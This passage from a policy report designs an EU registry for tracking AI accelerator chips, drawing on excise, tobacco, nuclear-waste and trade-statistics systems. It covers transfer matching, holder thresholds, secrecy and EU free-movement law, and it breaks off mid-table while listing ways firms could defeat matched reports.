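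An exporter sending goods out through another member state must give the reference code to customs there. Customs officers must compare the electronic document with the export declaration before they release the goods. A dishonest exporter could leave the code off the declaration, but the movement would then stay open and the sender would be liable for the duty. A similar link would be useful for accelerators, because otherwise nothing would connect the customs record of an export to the record of the journey inside the EU.

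EMCS also covers some goods on which a trader has already paid duty. Article 36, as the Council of the European Union drafted it, requires a business that sends such goods to another member state for commercial purposes to submit a simplified electronic document. So the EU can impose a formality on goods already on sale in the single market, as long as it doesn't depend on a border check.

There is less public evidence about how well EMCS works. The Commission's description gives the number of users, but not the share of movements that stay open after the deadline or the tax lost on them. The outline of *EMCS*, the Commission's training course on the system, includes reminders of time limits and follow-up, so late reports are evidently common enough to need a procedure.

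### Tobacco, packet by packet

EMCS can show that a consignment of cigarettes reached a warehouse, but not where a particular packet came from. The EU's tobacco traceability system provides that information and has covered cigarettes and rolling tobacco since May 2019 and other tobacco products since May 2024.

Each member state appoints an independent issuer to generate the codes on tobacco packets, according to the preamble of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/574* (2018). Manufacturers therefore can't make up their own codes. They order them in advance and must use them within six months, a limit the European Commission (2018) set partly to prevent stockpiling. The issuer's code identifies the product and where it was made, and the manufacturer adds the time of production. Each code is checked after printing, and an anti-tampering device records the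 check on video or in a log file.

Businesses and their facilities need codes too, and the European Commission defines a facility broadly enough to include a vending machine. Packets must also have a tamper-proof security feature with visible and invisible elements, which the European Commission (2018) describes as a way for consumers and authorities to recognise genuine products. The packet's identifier, by contrast, helps to find out where a genuine packet left the legal supply chain.

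Scanning every packet at every warehouse would be impractical, so companies also put an identifier on each carton, case and pallet. A central record links each of these identifiers to those of the items inside. If a carton holds 10 packets, a case 50 cartons and a pallet 40 cases, a wholesaler that scans one pallet records the arrival of 10 × 50 × 40 = 20,000 packets. If it then sends half the cases to Lyon and half to Lille, it scans each case. The same method would suit a rack of 72 accelerators, whose owner might later sell it as separate servers.

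In the EU's tobacco tracking system, every business from the manufacturer to the last one before the shop reports arrivals and dispatches, generally within 24 hours. From May 2028, the limit for most events will be three hours. Each manufacturer or importer pays an independent company to store its data, and a second database holds a copy of everything for the member states and the Commission. Software can match the record of an identifier leaving one facility with the record of it arriving at another. Officials can also decode some of the information in a packet's identifier offline, using files from the organisations that issue the identifiers.

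Shops don't scan tobacco packets in or out, so the record ends with delivery to the shop. This is sensible for a product that customers smoke within days. But an accelerator may run for five years or more and have several owners, so a registry would most need to cover the period after delivery, which the tobacco system doesn't record.

The best recent evidence on illegal tobacco comes from the European Court of Auditors, although it did not test the traceability system itself. *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026) cites a Commission estimate that illicit products made up 8.8% of cigarette consumption in 2023 and cost public budgets EUR 13 billion a year. The auditors advise caution because the loss figure rests on external studies, and they found no reliable, independent estimate for the EU as a whole. Only four of the member states that replied to their survey had official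 data for estimating the market, while others relied on industry-funded studies.

Illegal factories explain much of why the EU still has a large illicit tobacco market even though it tracks individual packets. The auditors reported such sites in almost all member states. A factory that Spanish authorities shut down in 2023 had about 3 million packets and 31 tonnes of raw tobacco. Nobody had ordered genuine identifiers for those packets, so the tracking system had no record of them. The EU's traceability rules do not cover raw tobacco or cigarette machines, so investigators have no record of the ingredients either.

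The auditors also noted that seizures increasingly involved counterfeit rather than genuine products. This would be expected if traceability made legal cigarettes harder to divert, but it could have other causes, and the auditors found that nobody had assessed the overall effect of EU measures. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive (2014/40/EU)* (2026) is of limited help here. According to Agence Europe's *Tobacco control framework must evolve to respond to market developments*, the evaluation lists a stronger traceability system among the priorities for new legislation, but Table.Media's *Tobacco control* (2026) reported that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's evaluations, had rated it "negative".

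Most of this weakness would not apply to accelerators, because a criminal group that can set up a cigarette factory in a rented building and recover its costs within weeks cannot make a data-centre GPU. The closest equivalent to raw tobacco would be a loose GPU card, which a registry of complete servers would not cover.

### Radioactive waste and spent fuel

Council Directive 2006/117/Euratom applies to radioactive waste and to spent fuel, which is fuel already used in a reactor. It requires the consent of every member state concerned before a shipment leaves, including states it will only pass through.

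The holder of the waste applies to the authority in its own country, which sends the application to the authorities of the destination and transit states. Those authorities have two months to agree or refuse, and silence counts as agreement. They must give legal reasons for a refusal, and they may not set stricter conditions than their own law sets for domestic shipments. The authority in the country of origin then issues the authorisation, which can cover many shipments for up to three years. The recipient must acknowledge each delivery within 15 days. If a shipment can't be completed, the authority in the country of origin must ensure that the holder takes the waste back, unless there is another safe solution.

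The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023) has figures for 26 December 2017 to 25 December 2020, when the directive still applied to the United Kingdom:

| Shipments between member states | Authorisations | Shipments authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive waste | 153 | 1,618 |
| Spent fuel | 13 | 21 |
| Total | 166 | 1,639 |

The total comes to about 550 authorised shipments a year, but the figures do not include how many took place. Nine British authorisations covered 636 planned shipments, or 39% of the waste total. Two of them allowed 400 shipments to Germany and 200 to Sweden. About two thirds of the waste authorisations involved transit through another member state, so at least three governments had to deal with each of those applications.

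Governments rarely refuse applications to ship radioactive waste. Sweden turned down two from Czechia because the smelter due to treat the waste was temporarily unavailable. The Netherlands refused two transits of contaminated scrap metal because Dutch law does not treat such metal as radioactive waste if someone will recycle it, but the lorries still travelled under other Dutch rules. A registry of AI chips could have the same problem if member states disagreed about which chips it covered.

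The reporting is weaker than the procedure for giving consent. Member states report to the Commission only every three years, and the Commission found several faults in their 2020 reports:

- Seventeen of the 28 states used the authorisation registration number, the only simple way to connect one state's authorisation with another's consent.
- In a few cases a state reported an authorisation for several shipments without giving the number of shipments.
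- Some states left themselves out of the list of countries involved.
- The directive's system has no formal procedure for sharing news of a refusal or cancellation, so some states still listed their consent to authorisations that the issuing state had cancelled.

The Commission also said that its cross-checks of the authorisations had found no contradictions, which is hard to reconcile with the cancelled ones. It judged that the reports had improved over the four reporting periods. Two member states suggested making the standard form digital, and one of them already had its own editable version. The results came out in February 2023, so a shipment authorised in January 2018 entered the published totals five years later. Reporting this slow is adequate for checking whether governments apply the directive, but it would not help find a missing container.

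The Commission's document mentions another Euratom system that is closer to an item registry. Member states keep national electronic registries of high-activity radioactive sources, such as those in cancer-treatment machines, and of the people who hold them. Access is restricted, so a government can keep a list of valuable and dangerous objects without publishing their locations. The document does not say how often the national registries exchange data.

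### Monthly trade statistics

Intrastat began in 1993, when the single market ended the customs declarations that governments had used to compile statistics on trade between member states. A firm reports if its annual trade with other member states is above a threshold, which each country sets separately for goods sent (dispatches) and goods received (arrivals). In 2025 the German thresholds were EUR 1 million for dispatches and EUR 3 million for arrivals, and reports were due by the tenth working day of the following month. If an eight-chip server costs EUR 250,000, a German seller would reach the dispatch threshold by sending four a year to other member states, so many firms that trade in large AI systems probably report already.

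Each line gives an eight-digit tariff code, the other member state, the value, the weight and, for some codes, the number of items. For dispatches it also gives the country of origin and the buyer's VAT number. It does not include a serial number or model name. If the distributor in Rotterdam sent 60 AI servers and 500 ordinary ones under the same code to one Polish customer in a month, they could all appear in a single line.

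The Dutch figure for goods sent to Poland should equal the Polish figure for goods received from the Netherlands, but the two often differ. One firm may be below its country's reporting threshold while the other is above its own, or the firms may use different codes for the same goods or report in different months. Statistical offices call these gaps asymmetries and investigate the large ones to improve the totals, but they do not check whether individual shipments arrived.

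Since 2022, national statistical offices have exchanged company-level data on dispatches. The Polish office, for example, can now use Dutch records to estimate arrivals from the Netherlands, and ask fewer Polish firms to report. This saves work, but the Polish figure may no longer be independent evidence that the goods arrived. A chip registry that used the seller's report in place of the buyer's would lose that check.

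Intrastat exempts goods sent abroad for repair and, in general, goods that will return within 24 months without processing or a change of owner. A data centre could therefore lend servers to a sister company in another country for a year without an Intrastat entry. An export-control investigator also could not simply ask for the company data Intrastat collects, because the law generally reserves it for statistical use.

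### The four systems side by side

| | EMCS | Tobacco traceability | Directive 2006/117 | Intrastat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit recorded | Consignment | Packet, with codes for cartons, cases and pallets | Shipment, with a list of packages | Monthly total by tariff code and partner country |
| Notice | Before departure | Generally after each movement | Consent before departure | After the end of the month |
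| Who matches the two ends | National authorities, using a shared reference code | Software and officials, using the identifiers | National authorities, from the acknowledgement of receipt | Statistical offices, by comparing totals |
| Time limits | Report of receipt within 5 working days | Generally 24 hours; 3 hours from May 2028 | 2 months for consent; 15 days to acknowledge receipt | Set nationally; 10 working days in Germany |
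| Where the data are | Linked national systems with a shared register of traders | Separate stores for each manufacturer or importer, with a central copy | National authorities; summary to the Commission every 3 years | National offices, which exchange company data; EU totals at Eurostat |
| Published evidence | More than 190,000 users; no rate of unclosed movements | Illicit share of cigarettes about 8.8% in 2023 | 1,639 shipments authorised in three years | Differences between countries' totals |

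### Central and linked records

Excise duty belongs to the member states, so each keeps its own records, and EMCS passes standard messages between them. Both governments and both companies use the same reference code, so a reply automatically refers to the right movement. Under the waste directive, authorities also exchange documents directly, but only some of them put the common number in their reports to the Commission. The difference in quality between the two systems suggests that linked national systems can work well if every participant has to use the same identifier and messages. The comparison is limited, because a few hundred waste shipments a year would hardly justify a network like EMCS.

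Linked systems need rules for when one of them fails. If the French system is down, the distillery can still send its brandy with a fallback document containing the same data, as long as it tells the French authorities first. It must submit the electronic version once the system is working again. If the Polish system is down, the warehouse sends a fallback report. Each member state decides what counts as unavailable, so there could be 27 definitions. A single European system would need only one definition, but its failure would affect everyone at once.

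In the tobacco tracking system, member states appoint the issuers of the codes, but officials in any of them can consult the central copy of the data, so investigators do not have to ask colleagues abroad about each movement. Central data does not guarantee cooperation, however. The European Court of Auditors examined ten tobacco seizures in each of four member states and found that authorities had cooperated with another member state in 14 of the 40 cases, between two and five per country. Some of the 40 may have had no foreign connection, but customs authorities in all four countries wanted faster and more structured exchanges, and they used different channels for the same kind of information.

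Access rights can be a problem even inside the Commission. OLAF, its anti-fraud office, investigates tobacco smuggling but cannot access a customs database on incoming cargo that the Commission's tax and customs department can use. The law creating a central chip registry would have to name the offices that could search it, or investigators might be unable to see the records they needed even if the registry were complete.

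The EU is moving towards central customs records. A reform that the Commission proposed in 2023 would create an EU customs authority and a data hub for information on goods that cross the external border. The Council and the European Parliament reached a political agreement on the reform in March 2026, but had not formally adopted it when the auditors finished their report in July. The hub could be a good starting point for a chip registry by showing which accelerators had entered the EU, but it would not by itself track a server moved from Rotterdam to Warsaw.

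### What tax and market structure make possible

EMCS shows that a sender can open a record before departure without a long wait at the warehouse gate, and that a receiver can close it within days. Euratom normally has no record of a fuel shipment until the monthly reports arrive. But EMCS is fast largely because so much duty is at stake. A container can hold about 10 million cigarettes, and at the EU minimum of EUR 90 per 1,000 the duty on them is at least EUR 900,000. Accelerators carry no excise duty. A distributor that sends 60 servers worth EUR 15 million to Warsaw wants to know that they arrived, but has no financial reason to tell a government. A registry would need some other pressure, such as fines or a rule that the seller remains the recorded holder until the buyer confirms receipt.

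The tobacco system traces individual items, whereas Euratom follows batches, which are individual items only if the operator defines them that way. Marking every cigarette packet is practical partly because a few large companies make most legal cigarettes on fast production lines and can spread the cost of the equipment over billions of packets. The accelerator market is even more concentrated, and manufacturers already give their products serial numbers, so marking them should cost little. Chip makers may also not need an independent body to issue their codes. Tobacco companies were once suspected of supplying smugglers, which is a reason not to let them generate their own codes, but chip makers have less obvious motives to issue duplicates.

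The two industries differ in what happens after the first sale. Tobacco manufacturers and wholesalers handle nearly all the movements that the system records, and do so daily. Accelerators pass to cloud companies, universities, leasing firms and second-hand dealers, some of which will make one transfer a year and forget the rules in between. Having few chip manufacturers makes it easier to create the list of chips, but does little to keep it up to date.

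Directive 2006/117 goes further than Euratom's accounts because it lets a government stop a shipment before it starts. The two-month wait is workable because only a few hundred shipments a year need permission and a small number of plants treat most of the waste. Germany and Sweden gave 59% of destination countries' consents for waste shipments. The delay is also tolerable for waste that has been in storage for years, but a data centre waiting for replacement servers would lose two months of use. Sellers would complain, with some justification, that the EU had reintroduced the formalities it abolished in 1993.

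Under Intrastat, ordinary companies in every industry report monthly on their trade with other member states, and a threshold exempts the smallest. The system does not depend on tax or on a small number of producers. It is better evidence than Euratom that ordinary firms would put up with monthly reports on chips, because Euratom deals with a specialised industry that expects close supervision. Adding serial numbers to the reports would be harder to justify under statistical law, because statisticians do not need to know where each server went.

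## How a chip transfer would be recorded and matched

Researchers have proposed AI chip registries since at least 2023, usually to enforce export controls or to check that governments keep to an agreement on AI development. Most cover the United States or the whole world. An EU registry would have to combine these proposals with the European methods for tracking nuclear fuel, brandy and cigarettes.

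### What the proposals would record

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on verifying rules about the training of large AI models, includes an early proposal for recording chip transfers. It suggests a directory that links each chip's unique ID to its owner and is updated whenever someone resells or damages a chip. Inspectors would use it to find out which chips a company owns before checking a sample of them. A consortium of governments would run the directory, much as the IAEA carries out inspections for its members. Individual buyers could be exempt as long as they held only a small share of the chips.

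*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) proposed an international registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers. The producer would add a physical identifier to each chip during production. Sastry and colleagues thought governments should first work out which privacy interests the tracking might infringe and how far to exempt small consumers.

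Later proposals differ mainly in how much else the registry would hold. In Fist and Grunewald's 2023 version, holders report possession, transfer and decommissioning, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds the place of use and a declared purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a record that runs from fabrication to destruction and compares it to nuclear material accountancy. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a much more intrusive log, in which data-centre operators record the work their chips do. The most detailed form would let an inspector repeat a training run. A registry meant only to follow chips between countries can leave out their declared purpose and the work they do.

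American proposals such as the *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy* and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) would have the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces US export controls, keep the records. With a central list, BIS could pick serial numbers at random and order the owners to send those chips to a US embassy or consulate within a day or two. Its current files can't replace such a list because they show what exporters have shipped to a customer over the years, not what the customer still has. The exception is a programme for approved data centres abroad, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald think it would be infeasible to follow every chip through its sales documents, since many small resellers stand between a few large distributors and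 the final customers.

In March 2026, a US House committee approved a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to verify their location. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce collect data from exporters and monitor how customers use the chips.

Researchers widely support a chip registry. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included a chip location registry and six included production tracking. Two of the eight proposals have the same lead author, which weakens this evidence. The paper also assessed only technical feasibility, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty issues, which are most of the problems the EU would face.

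### What to count

The design below is inferred from these proposals and from the European systems already in use. No authority has adopted it.

A server keeps the same serial number after a technician removes its accelerators. The registry would therefore count accelerators and record which server holds each one, as the tobacco system links packets to cartons. For accelerators on separate cards, the registry would count each card as one unit. If an accelerator combines two pieces of silicon in one package, the registry would count the package, since nobody sells the halves separately.

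The record also has to stay accurate when operators replace chips during repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. That is about five chips a year in one fleet, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different. At 0.45%, the operator of the Warsaw data centre with 8,388 accelerators would replace about 38 a year, and a Gigafactory with 100,000 would replace about 450, more than one a day.

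Each replacement would need one line in the registry listing the server's number, the chip removed and the chip installed. The removed chip would stay in the site's book inventory until it went back to the maker or to a recycler. Otherwise, an operator could report a working chip as replaced and sell it.

A label is also easy to forge or move to another device. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for a first check and confirming doubtful cases cryptographically. Advanced accelerators contain a secret key that can confirm the chip's identity when someone switches it on. The registry would store both the printed number and the built-in identity, and the built-in identity would take precedence if the two differed. Older chips without such a key would have only the label.

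Operators would count chips rather than weigh them, so the registry could omit Euratom's entries for measurement differences. Tracking each item would be harder, because a card can be sold through online auctions several times, while a fuel assembly weighs hundreds of kilograms and has perhaps one or two owners before it is spent.

### Which chips and which holders

Euratom uses the effective kilogram to weigh materials by their strategic value. A comparable unit for chips is the H100-equivalent, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define by the speed of Nvidia's H100. It performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying the two figures gives its score:

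989 × 16 = 15,824

A draft treaty would require monitoring of any group of linked or neighbouring chips that exceeded 16 H100-equivalents (a total score of 253,184) or had more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two eight-chip H100 servers total exactly 16 H100-equivalents and would not be covered, but adding a third would bring the total to 24 and exceed the limit. A single eight-chip server would also exceed it if its chips were 2.5 times as fast as H100s, since it would count as 20 H100-equivalents.

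Scher and colleagues set their limit at 16 H100-equivalents to make secret training difficult without burdening ordinary people, but a smuggler can make a profit on far fewer. An EU registry could therefore require sellers to report every sale of a covered chip, however small, and require only holders of more than 16 H100-equivalents to register a site, count their stock and confirm receipts. If a company bought eight H100s from each of three distributors, no distributor would know that the company had passed the limit, but the registry's records would show it. The limit should apply to the whole corporate group, so that a firm could not avoid it by dividing the chips among subsidiaries.

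The rule also needs a list of covered models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) leaves open whether consumer graphics cards should be exempt and what counts as a data centre. *Ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, a proposal on an online forum, favours starting with a wide list because removing a model later is easier than finding chips that nobody registered. It also warns that chipmakers design around definitions, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20 in response to US export controls. The EU could start from the 2025 export-control entry for integrated circuits, which sellers already have to check, and add models by name. The list would then change whenever that entry did, so the registry would need a rule for chips that are no longer covered.

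### Owner, operator and site

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites that public sources could confirm, so a registry with legal powers should do better. Still, the gap suggests that the registry needs separate fields for a chip's owner and its location.

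Suppose a German leasing company owns 50 servers, an Irish cloud company runs them, and they stand in a rented hall near Warsaw. As under Euratom, the operator, here the cloud company, would have to report to the registry because it controls access to the machines. The record would also name the owner. If the leasing company sold the lease to a French bank, the owner would change, but this would not count as a transfer. If the cloud company lent ten servers to a sister company in Prague, that would count as a transfer even though nothing was sold. Intrastat leaves out such loans of up to 24 months, but a location registry would have to include them. Renting out computing time over the internet would be neither a transfer nor a sale.

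Each operator would report by accounting site, which takes the place of Euratom's material balance area. A site would be one operator's covered chips at one address, as long as the operator could record everything entering and leaving and could count the stock on request. A warehouse or repair workshop at another address would be a separate site. A landlord with 30 tenants in one building would not report the tenants' chips, but would have to give the registry a list of the tenants that had any. Larger sites would mean fewer reports but give an inspector more racks to search.

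The registry would also need an initial inventory of existing chips. When a country joins the EU, its nuclear operators have 30 days to send the European Commission an inventory of all the nuclear material they hold. Chip holders would all have to file their inventories at the same time, and a firm that left out some of its stock could keep those chips out of the registry for years. Distributors' past sales records would help check the inventories, but they would be least useful for chips that had already changed hands privately.

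### How chips enter and leave the accounts

An importer would list its chips in the registry before filing the customs declaration. It could put the registry's reference in the declaration's space for references to supporting documents. Chips that arrive loose for assembly into servers at an EU factory would enter the registry individually, and the factory would report which server each one went into.

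When exporting chips, the sender would put the registry reference on the export declaration. Customs would confirm that the goods had left, and the registry would close the chips' records without deleting them. If a serial number from a closed record later appeared at a site in the EU, someone would have either reimported the chip without declaring it or copied its label.

Scrapping needs the most care because a false report of it is so easy to make. Euratom allows its controls to end once material is irrecoverable, but for most categories of waste the operator must apply with reasons, and the Commission checks whether the case meets the conditions. For chips, recyclers could register as sites, take delivery like any other receiver and confirm destruction by serial number. The registry could also compare failure rates. A site that scrapped 5% of its chips in a year, when others replaced about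 0.5%, would warrant an inspection. Shavit similarly suggests an investigation when many of one owner's chips are lost or destroyed.

### One EU body or linked national registries

The registry could be one EU body that takes reports directly from operators, as in Euratom, or a set of linked national registries, as in the excise system.

The strongest reason for a single body is that it could detect copied labels more easily. If a firm in Spain and a firm in Finland both declared a chip with the same number, a central index would show the conflict at once. Linked registries would find it only if they all regularly compared their complete lists.

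Governments have reasons to prefer their own registries. Export licences are a national responsibility, and the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states, so defence ministries would resist sending site lists to the Commission. The Euratom Treaty itself gives the Commission powers over nuclear material, but for chips the Commission would need a new regulation, probably under the EU's powers over the internal market or over trade policy, which is the legal basis for the Dual-Use Regulation.

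As a compromise, an EU index could hold little more than each chip's serial number, site code and status, while national authorities kept the names, addresses and contracts behind the codes. Staff would use the index to match records and search for duplicates, and would ask a national authority for the other details only when something failed to match. Defence sites could have their own code, like Euratom's code for material that leaves its safeguards, so that the index would at least show how many chips had left the civilian accounts. Splitting the data this way would add some delay to each query, but governments would probably not accept an index that held more.

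### The steps of a transfer

The protocol below takes its notice and its five-day receipt from the excise system, and its signed handovers from Euratom.

1. The sender gives notice. It enters both site codes, the serial numbers of the servers and chips, the carrier and the expected date of arrival. Software checks that the sender holds those chips and that the receiving site exists, then returns a transfer reference.
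2. On the day of dispatch the sender confirms that the goods have left. The chips' status changes to "in transit", and the sender remains answerable for them.
3. Each carrier and depot signs for the consignment under the transfer reference. A depot that keeps it for more than 48 hours also informs the registry, which Euratom does not require of carriers.
4. The receiver scans the servers and reports their numbers within five working days of arrival. It confirms the individual chips when it first switches the servers on and can read their built-in identities.
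5. Software matches the sender's list with the receiver's.
6. If no receipt has come five working days after the expected arrival, the software alerts both companies and the registry's staff.
7. Staff query any mismatch with the sender, the carriers and the receiver, who have three working days to answer. Chips that nobody can find get the status "missing".

For the matching, let S be the set of serial numbers that the sender dispatched and R the set that the receiver reported. The software produces two lists:

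missing = numbers in S but not in R

unexpected = numbers in R but not in S

The lists of missing and unexpected numbers are both empty when everything has arrived. Comparing totals would be a much weaker check. If a thief replaced eight of 1,000 accelerators with cheaper ones, the sender and receiver would both report 1,000, but the software would list eight missing numbers and eight unexpected ones. A mistyped digit would also put one number on each list, but a check digit in the number would catch most of these errors before anyone submitted the form.

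The receiver would confirm chips separately from servers because a sealed server may sit in a warehouse for months. Until someone switches it on, the registry would show it as received but unopened. If the chips turned out to be missing, investigators would have to examine a much longer period.

### A thousand accelerators from Ireland to Poland

Suppose an operator near Dublin has 5,000 accelerators and a data centre near Warsaw has 3,000. The Irish operator sells the Polish data centre 125 eight-chip servers, or 1,000 accelerators, and neither site has any other transfers. The lorries leave on Monday 1 March 2027 and take a direct ferry to the continent. On the shorter route through Great Britain, the goods would leave the EU for a few hours under a customs transit procedure, creating a separate record. The lorries arrive on Thursday 4 March, and staff in Poland unload 124 servers.

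The Polish operator reports on the last permitted day under either rule. For the five-day rule that is Thursday 11 March. Under Euratom's monthly deadlines, both companies' March reports are due by 15 April. The registry's figures would be as follows, with the accelerators at the Irish site, at the Polish site and in transit:

| Date | Event | Five-day rule | Monthly reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 26 February | Irish operator gives notice (five-day rule only) | 5,000 / 3,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 3,000 / 0 |
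| Monday 1 March | 125 servers leave | 4,000 / 3,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 3,000 / 0 |
| 2 and 3 March | Servers on the road | 4,000 / 3,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 3,000 / 0 |
| Thursday 4 March | 124 servers arrive | 4,000 / 3,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 3,000 / 0 |
| 5 to 10 March | Polish staff check the delivery | 4,000 / 3,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 3,000 / 0 |
| Thursday 11 March | Five-day receipt due | 4,000 / 3,992 / 8 | 5,000 / 3,000 / 0 |
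| 12 March to 14 April | Query under the five-day rule; answers due 16 March | 4,000 / 3,992 / 8 | 5,000 / 3,000 / 0 |
| Thursday 15 April | March reports due | 4,000 / 3,992 / 8 | 4,000 / 3,992 / 8 |

Both rules produce the same figures, but the five-day rule produces them 35 days earlier. Under Euratom's three-week limit for answers, an explanation might not arrive until 6 May, 66 days after the lorries left. Under the five-day rule, it would be due 15 days after they left. Daily reports of receipt would be faster still, but five days give a warehouse time to unpack 125 heavy machines and correct its scanning errors.

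To identify the missing chips, the software needs the list from the sender's notice. Suppose the servers are numbered 1 to 125 and the accelerators 1 to 1,000 in the same order. Polish staff have scanned every server except number 87, which held accelerators 689 to 696. The "missing" list then contains only those eight numbers, and the "unexpected" list is empty.

Euratom's form might have been less helpful, because the operator decides what makes up a batch. If the Irish operator had reported the consignment as a single batch, its line would list 1,000 items and the Polish line 992, with nothing to identify the missing eight. If it had reported each server as a batch, 124 pairs of lines would match and server 87 would have no match, but staff would still need the packing list to learn which accelerators were inside. A chip registry should therefore define the unit in its rules rather than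 let operators choose it.

The signed receipts then narrow down where the server disappeared. If the carrier signed for 125 servers near Dublin, and a depot at the ferry port signed for 125 and handed over 124, the depot was the last to accept server 87. Shavit proposes a similar rule for unfinished chips on their way from the factory, under which the most recent holder is responsible for a loss. The server may only have been misplaced in the depot. If the depot cannot find it, the registry marks its eight accelerators as missing and rejects any notice, import or export that includes them. This would not stop someone from running the accelerators without ever reporting them, and on-chip location checks might then be the only way to find the chips.

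An honest buyer missing a EUR 250,000 server would complain long before any of these deadlines. The registry's deadlines matter most when the buyer does not complain, perhaps because it arranged the loss.

### Cost to small holders

Reporting would be new to a university department or small firm, whose staff might use the system once in three years. Holders of fewer than 16 H100-equivalents, however, would only have to report sales, which would take a few minutes each with the serial number at hand. Holders slightly above that limit could send one stock report a year, as small holders of nuclear material do when nothing has changed.

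The EU has exempted private individuals from reporting before. According to the preamble of the 1991 Intrastat regulation, in the copy on the legal site Lexploria, a duty to supply statistics would be inconvenient for them at the very least, and checking their answers would take excessive means. The same argument applies to a hobbyist with one card. The weakness of the exemption is that an authority that cannot check small holders will not know how many chips they have.

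The number could be significant. Epoch traced chips to identified owners and to a group it attributed to China, but 3.36 million chips, about one in six worldwide, fell into neither category. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the holders as a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them towards cloud services, to keep the hardware in a few large data centres. This would make a registry easier to run, but it would deny ordinary equipment to people who have done nothing wrong. Requiring sellers to report each sale would serve much of the same purpose with less burden on these buyers.

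### Commercial secrecy

Competitors and thieves would want to see a chip registry's figures, and nuclear operators face a similar risk. The European Commission's 2025 regulation applies its internal security rules to everything nuclear operators report, and the preamble commits the Commission to making every effort to protect commercial and industrial secrets.

The chip registry could also hold less data, since it does not need prices or the purpose of the chips. Because the EU index would be separate from the national files, someone who stole the index would get site codes without addresses. Each company would see only its own stock and transfers. Carriers could use the transfer reference instead of a description of the load, as Euratom allows for consignments that might attract thieves.

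Even with these measures, a thief who stole the index could probably work out which codes belonged to the largest data centres from the totals alone. The registry could store scrambled versions of the serial numbers, but makers issue numbers in predictable patterns. Unless the scrambling used a secret key, an attacker could scramble every possible number the same way and look for matches. The registry's staff would still need the totals for each site, so companies would have to trust the staff with them.

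### Free movement of goods

Articles 34 and 35 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bar member states from limiting the quantity of goods imported from or exported to one another, and from adopting measures with an equivalent effect. Article 36 allows exceptions for reasons such as public security, unless they amount to arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The European Commission's *Guide on Articles 34-36 of the Treaty* provides official guidance for national authorities and businesses.

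A reporting duty does not ban anything, so the hard question is whether its effect is equivalent to a ban. A textbook chapter, *General Definition of a Measure Equivalent to a Quantitative Restriction*, explains that measures with an equivalent effect reduce imports indirectly, which makes cause and effect hard to prove. The Court of Justice has therefore drawn broad distinctions between types of rule. In Dassonville (1974) it included any national trading rule capable of hindering trade between member states, even potentially. Belgium had required an official certificate of origin for Scotch whisky, which traders could not easily get if they had bought the whisky in France, where it was in free circulation. In Keck (1993) the Court excluded rules on how traders sell goods, provided that they affect domestic and imported products equally.

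If Poland alone required a registration certificate before anyone could bring in an accelerator, the rule would closely resemble the Belgian one. A duty to report moves afterwards, using the same form for a move to Warsaw from Kraków as from Dublin, would be much easier to defend. In the Eismann tax case, which VATupdate summarises, an Italian court asked whether requiring documents to accompany goods transported within Italy conflicted with the equal treatment of domestic and cross-border transactions. Euratom avoids unequal treatment by using one code for every shipment inside the EU, and a chip registry could do the same.

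Poland could also rely on public security. In Richardt (1991), the Court accepted that a member state could protect its external security by requiring special authorisation for strategic goods passing through its territory. The case concerned equipment for making memory circuits that was being sent from France to the Soviet Union through Luxembourg. But the Court added that penalties must be proportionate, so confiscating a server because its owner filed a report late would be hard to justify.

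An EU regulation would be legally safer than 27 national laws. The treaty's rules on free movement also bind the EU's own institutions, but the Court gives them more latitude than it gives member states. In Kieffer and Thill (1997), a case about traders in Luxembourg who had not filed their Intrastat declarations, the Court accepted that the declarations restricted trade to some extent but upheld them as a proportionate way to produce the statistics that the single market needed. A chip registry would require more detail than Intrastat, from fewer firms, and its purpose would have to justify the extra detail.

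The notice before dispatch is the part most open to challenge. The notice is a reporting duty as long as software returns the transfer reference within minutes and nobody can refuse the reference for a lawful transfer between registered sites. If an official could hold the lorries in Dublin while considering the notice, it would become a licence requirement. The Dual-Use Regulation requires licences for transfers inside the EU only for its most sensitive items and in a few special cases.

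## How chips could go missing between two reports

The transfer protocol would soon reveal a server left behind in a depot, but it would work less well against a company that wanted the server to disappear. Two matching reports show only that two companies made the same claim, and if neither company reports a transfer, there is no mismatch to detect. VAT on trade between member states has the same problem because it also depends on reports from the seller and the buyer, and fraudsters have exploited the delay between them for decades.

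### Four ways to defeat matched reports

Suppose someone wants to take 20 eight-chip servers, or 160 accelerators, out of the registry's reach. There are four main ways to do it:

| What happens | What the registry shows | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver vanishes: a new company confirms delivery, then empties its hall and closes | 160 chips in stock at the new site | A visit, or a missed stock report |
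| The receiver confirms falsely: it copies the numbers from the packing list while the servers go elsewhere | A matched transfer | A check of the chips' built-in identities |
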